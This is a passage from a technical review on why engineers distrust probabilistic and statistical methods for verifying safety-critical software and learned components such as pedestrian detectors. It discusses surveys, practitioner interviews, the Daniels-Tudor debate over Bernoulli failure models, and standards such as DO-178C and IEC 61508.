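Another of the nine is about cars. Shi, Alawieh and colleagues (2016) estimate very low failure rates with subset sampling, which works much like multilevel splitting. In their experiments, subset sampling was 15.2 times as fast as plain random sampling.

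Some of the review's classifications look arbitrary. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues calculate Bayesian confidence intervals, yet the review lists their paper under formal methods. It lists the next paper in its numbering, a 2015 paper by Scheibler and colleagues on verifying neural networks, under probabilistic methods, so the review may have swapped the two by mistake. Broderick wrote two papers on verifying neural flight controllers. The review counts the 2004 paper as probabilistic and the other, Broderick (2005), *Adaptive verification for an on-line learning neural-based flight control system*, as control theory. It also included a paper on drone collision avoidance by Zou and colleagues specifically to cover probabilistic approaches, but counted it under test case design.

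The respondents may never have read any of this work, but an engineer who looked for probabilistic methods in 2017 would have found mostly research on flight controllers that no airline used. Jacklin (2008) reports in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that certification problems had kept controllers that truly learn out of commercial service. The rating can't apply to Zhao and colleagues' conservative Bayesian studies of self-driving cars, Kläs and colleagues' combined calculation for stop signs or EASA's request for generalisation bounds, because these all came after the survey.

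### The favourites also need statistics

The workshop participants singled out simulation and safety cages as especially promising, although safety cages were not among the five families. Both approaches need statistics to support a claim about risk.

Simulated tests that search for difficult situations reveal failures but don't show how often they would occur in use. SMIRK's grid of tests has the same limitation. If a team instead draws 10,000 encounters at random from the operational profile and sees 40 collisions, it can put an upper bound of 0.52% on the simulated failure rate at 95% confidence. Such confidence bounds belong to the family of methods the respondents liked least.

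Engineers who rely on simulation know it has limits. Knauss and colleagues interviewed 26 experts in five countries and found that virtual testing and simulation were among the main challenges in testing automated vehicles, according to a summary by Borg and colleagues. In a 2006 presentation, Jacklin called simulation the "backbone of verification", but warned that testing can't prove the absence of errors and depends on engineers to think of every scenario.

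The difficulty with a safety cage is deciding when it should act. Borg and colleagues envisaged a cage that monitors the network's input and hands control to conventional software "when uncertainties grow too large", so somebody has to define "too large". Suppose the team fixes a threshold, then tests it on 1,000 independent new images of ordinary traffic, and ten exceed it. The team can estimate that the cage will reject about 1% of ordinary images, and can say with 95% confidence that it will reject at most 1.7%. As with any monitor, a claim about risk also requires knowing how often the cage catches the inputs it should reject.

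The engineers surveyed gave probabilistic methods their lowest rating. The definition of these methods includes three examples, one of which, uncertainty calculation, is a tool the researchers' preferred design would need.

Workshop participants also raised statistical questions. They wondered whether they could treat a network's misclassifications as hardware failures and, if so, whether the hardware failure targets in ISO 26262 would apply. They asked which measures of accuracy should serve as requirements, and they saw a need to measure how well training data match the conditions of use.

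### A later survey

Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) report a larger survey in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*. They collected answers between April and June 2019, also from a convenience sample. Of the 129 people who started, the 110 who had worked on autonomous systems or had developed software from formal models went on to the main questions. Space was the largest field, with 40% of those who named one, and only 9% worked in the automotive industry.

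The survey asked how teams had verified their autonomous components during development and monitored them in use. It did not ask how promising they found each approach, so its results cannot confirm or contradict the 2017 ranking. Teams may use a method because it is cheap or required by a standard, and they may not use one they find promising because it is not ready.

Thirty-eight respondents described 58 autonomous components in detail. About seven of these (12%) used machine learning, while 35% used explicit rules. Even a clear preference for one way of checking these components would therefore be weak evidence about checking neural networks.

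Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating their survey to find out how practice has changed since 2019. A repeat of the 2017 ratings would be more informative if respondents rated runtime uncertainty estimates separately from claims about failure rates and explained their ratings, and if "I don't know" were counted separately from blank answers.

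## Why engineers distrust the numbers, and the replies

The 2017 survey recorded how engineers rated probabilistic methods, but not why. Other engineers have explained their distrust, but usually of something slightly different. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners about methods that calculate confidence in a whole safety case. Daniels and Tudor object to failure rates for conventional software. The reasons given in these sources are therefore only indirect evidence of why the surveyed engineers gave the ratings they did, and some do not apply to learned components.

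### Nineteen interviews about confidence scores

Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, so this was another convenience sample. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, and nine had worked on assurance cases in the car industry.

Thirteen interviewees had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. Two had no opinion because they didn't know the methods, and three gave unclear answers. Only the one with the positive opinion and one whose opinion was unclear had used such a method on a real system. Of the 13 critics, 11 already knew of the methods, one first heard of them in the interview, and it was unclear how much the last one knew. Their opinions don't seem to come from projects in which the numbers misled anyone, though an engineer can have good reasons for not trying a method.

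The critics doubted that the methods give correct results. Some said "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one too. Others thought a single figure leaves out too much of the detail in a safety case. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident the system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics. Critics also doubted that engineers can turn even a good understanding of their own processes into reliable inputs.

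Diemert and colleagues don't say how many participants gave each of these reasons. They counted barriers to assessing confidence, but some of those counts also cover qualitative methods, such as review.

| Barrier | Participants (of 19) | Does it affect a failure rate measured in tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work | 13 | Yes, mostly in testing and labelling |
| Inadequate guidance | 12 | Yes |
| Results hard to interpret | 10 | Less, because engineers can compare the rate with a target |
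| Subjective judgements | 9 | Mainly in the choice of a prior and an operational profile |
| Doubt about the assessment itself | 9 | Yes, through the assumptions behind the tests |
| Immature methods | 8 | Less, because the basic formulas are old and well understood |

The extra work can be considerable. One method based on Dempster-Shafer theory needs four numbers for each element at the bottom of the argument and three for each element above, so an industrial safety case with about 500 elements would need between 1,500 and 2,000. A zero-failure bound needs only the number of tests and a confidence level, although running the tests also takes work.

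Confidence scores are also harder to interpret than failure rates. When a score rises from 0.82 to 0.87, engineers have no accepted threshold for judging whether the system is ready. They can compare a bound on the failure probability with a target, such as the 1 in 1,000 in the braking claim.

The one supporter used a Bayesian method and found that experts give more useful judgements when they can react to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one. This may be true, but an arbitrary figure can also bias their judgements towards it.

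All 19 participants relied on review, and 12 also looked for defeaters, which are specific reasons why an argument might be wrong. One participant's organisation found about 25 problems this way that its earlier safety cases had missed. Searching for defeaters is probably a better way to find flaws in an argument than calculating a score, but it doesn't measure how often a detector misses pedestrians.

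### Whether software can have a failure rate

Daniels and Tudor argue that software, unlike mechanical parts, doesn't corrode or wear out, so its reliability is either 1 or 0. Tudor had made a similar argument in an email exchange with Bev Littlewood, one of the founders of software reliability research. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, gave the usual reply that the randomness lies in the inputs. Tudor accepted that the environment is almost certainly random, but not that the software is. Littlewood then suggested speaking of "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair".

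By then the disagreement was mostly about words. Littlewood had already pointed out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when failures occur.

The all-or-nothing view of reliability is useless for a learned component. Any realistic pedestrian detector misses some people, so its reliability under this view would be 0 whether it missed 1 person in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

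### Memory from one run to the next

Daniels and Tudor also object specifically to the Bernoulli process, the model behind the zero-failure formula. It assumes that every run has the same probability of success, whatever happened in earlier runs. They give several examples in which this assumption is false. Two direct replies appeared in the same journal that year: Littlewood and Strigini's *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022) and Ladkin's *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022).

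In one example, a program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so on the run after it reaches that number, it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong output. After 65,535 successes, a tester would calculate, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 1 in 21,900, even though the next run is certain to fail.

Ladkin replies that the tester has chosen the wrong unit as a trial. In a Bernoulli process, every trial must start from the same state, which engineers usually ensure by clearing the system's memory. Ladkin's example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor and resets completely after each shutdown command.

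Some software has to remember earlier inputs, for instance to detect that a temperature is rising too fast. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) treat the whole sequence of inputs from one reset to the next as a single input. The program is then "effectively stateless", and the usual formulas apply. By the same reasoning, a whole conversation with a language model could count as one input.

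The larger the unit counted as one test, the fewer tests a given record contains. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who has logged 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to claim SIL 3. Each trial lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its exact sequence of inputs will almost certainly never occur again. They conclude that the record is useless unless the same sequences recur in future. This condition is stricter than the mathematics requires. A pedestrian detector hardly ever sees the same image twice, but its test results carry over if the images in testing and in use come from the same distribution. The client's difficulty is showing that future input sequences will come from the same distribution as the logged ones.

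Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference if both amount to a million trials. But Daniels and Tudor are right about software that builds up state between restarts. A thousand copies of the counter program, each run 1,000 times, would produce a million successes, whereas one copy run a million times would fail 15 times. Tests therefore have to run as long without a restart as the system does in use.

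The objection about memory is weaker for a learned component. Unlike most conventional software, a network with fixed weights that classifies one image at a time has no memory. The objection still applies to networks that keep learning and to software that tracks objects from image to image.

### The leap day

In another of Daniels and Tudor's examples, a program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They write that by then a tester would have been highly confident that the program was correct.

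Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake, because the tests must sample all the dates on which the program will run. Ladkin adds that statistical models don't usually justify confidence about an input that was never tested.

For a single copy, the confidence bound holds in the example. At 95% confidence, 35,040 failure-free hours give an upper bound on the failure rate of one failure per 11,700 hours. The program's true rate is one failure every four years, or one per 35,064 hours, which is well within the bound. The tester would be wrong, however, to conclude that the program is correct.

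The bound fails badly for a fleet because the calculation treats the copies as independent. Suppose 10,000 copies run for the same four years. They collect 350 million hours without a failure, which gives a bound of one failure per 117 million hours. Then all 10,000 fail on the same day, because the date triggers the same fault in every copy. Cars with the same network face a similar problem when they all meet the first snowfall of winter.

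Software can also depend on inputs that nobody knows about. Ladkin recounts an experiment in the North Sea in which researchers jammed GPS signals and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component relied on it for timing. Ladkin answers that developers of safety-critical systems must know every input. Developers of a detector can list every pixel, but they don't know which patterns in the pixels affect the output.

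Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the one in the record, not just similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. The record contains none of the inputs that trigger this mode, but future use might include them.

In fact a small difference does only limited damage. If P is the tested profile and P′ the profile in use, then

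p(use) ≤ p(test) + d, with d = ½ Σ |P′(x) − P(x)|.

If the maintenance inputs make up 1 demand in 10,000 and everything else stays in proportion, d is 1 in 10,000. That is tolerable for a claim of 1 failure in 1,000, but not for a claim of 1 in 100,000. For a camera on public roads, an engineer would struggle to defend even a d of 1%.

### Clustered defects and clustered failures

Defects tend to cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no defects. An engineer who finds one defect should therefore expect more in the same component, but Daniels and Tudor know of no failure model that allows for this.

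Ladkin doesn't see what the clustering of faults has to do with a Bernoulli process. Ladkin is right about the failure probability, which depends on how often inputs trigger a failure, not on where the faults are in the code. But clustering matters after a repair. The failure that led to the repair is a sign that other faults remain nearby, so the engineer shouldn't assume that the program is now much better.

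Failures that cluster in time are a greater threat to the statistics. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, apply the model of correlated tests described earlier to a nuclear protection system. If x is the failure probability and λ is the probability that one failure follows another, the chance of n successes in a row is

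(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose the braking system fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, and 90% of failures are followed by another in the next encounter. The system then has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 encounters in the braking claim, compared with 5% if failures were independent. The test would need about 29,900 encounters to reduce that chance to 5%.

Daniels and Tudor were therefore right that the independence assumption matters, but assessors can do without it by using the conservative method described earlier. The model still assumes a constant failure probability, so it doesn't cover a counter that is certain to fail on a particular run. Littlewood and Strigini point to other models that don't assume a constant probability.

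### Starting again after every change

Daniels and Tudor require testers to start again whenever the software changes, unless they can show that the earlier results are still valid. Their opponents largely agree. Littlewood argued in 2000 that nothing in a program's earlier record limits the harm a bad fix can do, so the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new.

The Bayesian methods described earlier quantify the exception, but the resulting number is harder to justify for learned components. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible because nobody can explain the models well enough. This objection gains more force than Daniels and Tudor's others when the software is a network that developers keep retraining.

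The same rule is also a reason to keep old software. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have not had a software failure in decades. Because the software predates the current version of IEC 61508, the company would nominally have to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application, replacing a program that has an excellent record with one that has none. The old record counts only if the new application resembles the old ones, but engineers can investigate whether it does.

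### What thirty years of safe flying prove

Daniels and Tudor prefer evidence from service history. Aircraft makers have used the software standard DO-178B and its successor DO-178C for nearly 30 years, and in that time no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to these standards failed to meet its requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, but it gives no statistics. Its supporters would have to show that most of the systems reached the target of one failure in a billion hours, and that following the standard was the reason. Littlewood estimated in 2015 that the computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a rate of about one failure in 100 million hours. That rate is impressive, but it is ten times the target, and demonstrating it took hundreds of millions of hours in service.

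Daniels and Tudor also recommend formal methods. They describe an experiment with six automotive functions in which researchers planted 48 errors. Human reviewers, a commercial tool and a formal tool called Modelworks each found all 48. Modelworks also found a 49th error and was 60% to 80% faster, though Tudor's company makes it.

Mathematical rigour has not eliminated faults either. In *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), Ladkin wrote that the best results he knew of came from the company Praxis, whose published defect rates work out at about six defects in one system and four in another. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

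Daniels and Tudor themselves see requirements as the main weakness. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, partly because its software waited for weight on both main landing gear legs before deploying the spoilers. The requirements specified this behaviour, so a proof would have confirmed that the software was correct. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising pedestrians, so a proof would have even less to check the software against.

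### What standards lead engineers to expect

Engineers' opinions probably also depend on the standards they work to. Under DO-178C, developing software to a given level of rigour doesn't establish its failure rate. The standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as a program's structure or how quickly engineers find its defects, because these methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

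This passage concerns predictions from development data, which don't include tests of a finished program on its operational profile. It is therefore narrower than the rejection of statistical techniques for software that Daniels and Tudor take it to be. Littlewood also quotes a version that continues "at the level required for this purpose". This could mean that engineers can measure a failure rate, but the result would fall far short of aviation's target. If so, the objection doesn't apply to a target of 1 in 1,000.

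IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validating SIL 4 systems. Yet Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard assigns a failure probability to each safety function but doesn't require anyone to show that the software achieves it. The standard recommends development methods instead. They know of very few cases in which a developer has properly demonstrated the failure probability, so an engineer could follow the standard for years without seeing a good statistical argument.

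Bad statistical claims seem to be common. Assessors told Ladkin about developers who look up the trial counts in Annex D and simply "put in the numbers" from their service records. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper to replace the annex, which they consider sparse and sometimes misleading. For a SIL 3 function they ask for 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, a tenth of the annex's figure, because they use the lenient end of the SIL 3 range.

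Britain's nuclear industry has more experience with such arguments, because its regulators require statistical evaluation of emergency systems. The software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station only had to limit failures to one in 1,000 demands, because other safeguards, including a hard-wired secondary system, backed it up. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show, with high confidence, that it met this target.

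Fourteen of the 49 respondents in the 2017 survey worked in aerospace, where the main software standard assigns no failure rates. The published results don't show whether the aerospace respondents rated probabilistic methods lower than the others did. Salako and Muhammad note that ISO 26262 allows "proven in use" arguments for existing software, so the 20 respondents in the car industry may have been more used to arguments from experience.

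Neither aviation's position nor that of IEC 61508 fits a learned component well. Under DO-178C, engineers can't assign a failure rate, so they have to rely on requirements, tracing and structural coverage, all of which work poorly for neural networks. Probabilistic testing uses a learned component's measurable error rate, but the result is valid only under conditions like those that Ladkin and Littlewood set out.

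| Condition | Reactor shutdown device | Pedestrian detector with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends only on the current input | Yes, if engineers clear its memory after each demand | Yes, if it classifies one image at a time |
| Use follows the same distribution as the tests | Plausible after decades of experience with reactors | Doubtful, because roads, seasons and clothing change |
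| Testers notice every failure | Easy, because the device either sends its signal or doesn't | Requires a correct label for every image |
| Nothing else influences the result | Requires a search for hidden inputs such as GPS timing | Requires knowing which features of the image matter |

### Limits of arithmetic

Engineers distrust the numbers for three kinds of reasons. One is mathematical limits, mainly the very large number of tests needed to support claims about very rare failures.

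These limits are often less of a problem for a learned component than for conventional software when the claim is modest. A team can quickly run a detector on hundreds of thousands of stored images, and current detectors fail often enough for such a test to measure the rate. For a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the arithmetic is the same for both kinds of software, and retraining a learned component makes the problem worse because the count of test hours starts again.

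Formal methods avoid these limits where a proof is feasible, because a proof covers every input within its scope, but proofs are not yet feasible for large networks. Process guidelines avoid them only as long as nobody attaches a failure rate to the guidelines, because anyone who claims that a good process delivers one failure in a billion hours needs service records long enough to show it.

### Doubtful assumptions

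Engineers also distrust the assumptions behind the numbers. Most of these objections, except the one about memory, are stronger for learned components, because the operational profile is harder to describe, failures are harder to notice, and engineers can't trace what a new version has changed. The interviewees' complaint about arbitrary inputs is also stronger, because there are few comparable systems from which to derive a prior, and so is their complaint about lost detail, because one average can hide a high miss rate for children at dusk.

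The rival approaches also rest on assumptions. A proof depends on a specification and on assumptions about the environment. Process guidelines assume that good practice leads to safe products, but Ladkin wrote in 2005 that nobody had ever shown a reliable correlation between following a process model and the quality of the result. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its practices shows about a system's reliability. Engineers who make a statistical claim must at least state some of its assumptions, which others can then test.

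### Habits, training and rules

The remaining reasons are poor guidance, unfamiliar mathematics, sceptical regulators, and standards that don't call for failure rates. These reasons are weaker for learned components, because developers of neural networks routinely report error rates on test sets, and both EASA and ISO 21448 now call for numbers. However, reporting test-set error rates carries a risk, because a team may treat them as failure rates on the road.

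Process guidelines benefit from engineers' existing habit of working with audits and checklists. Formal methods are better established in the standards than they once were, but they require mathematics that many engineers never learned.

Better training could remove many of the doubts in this group. Diemert and colleagues recommend clear procedures, accessible teaching material, and trials on full-scale safety cases that also report how much work the methods take. The trials matter most because Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples suggest that some distrust of confidence scores is justified, and training engineers to use an unsound method would make things worse.

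Training would not satisfy every critic. Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners they respect who regard failure probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. They reply that a calculation is useful if it reveals weak grounds for confidence before a system enters service. But it is useful only if someone is prepared to delay the system when the number is bad, and several of the people Diemert and colleagues interviewed doubted this. Seven of the 19 interviewees named safety culture as a barrier, and only six said they had used confidence assessments to help decide whether to deploy a system.
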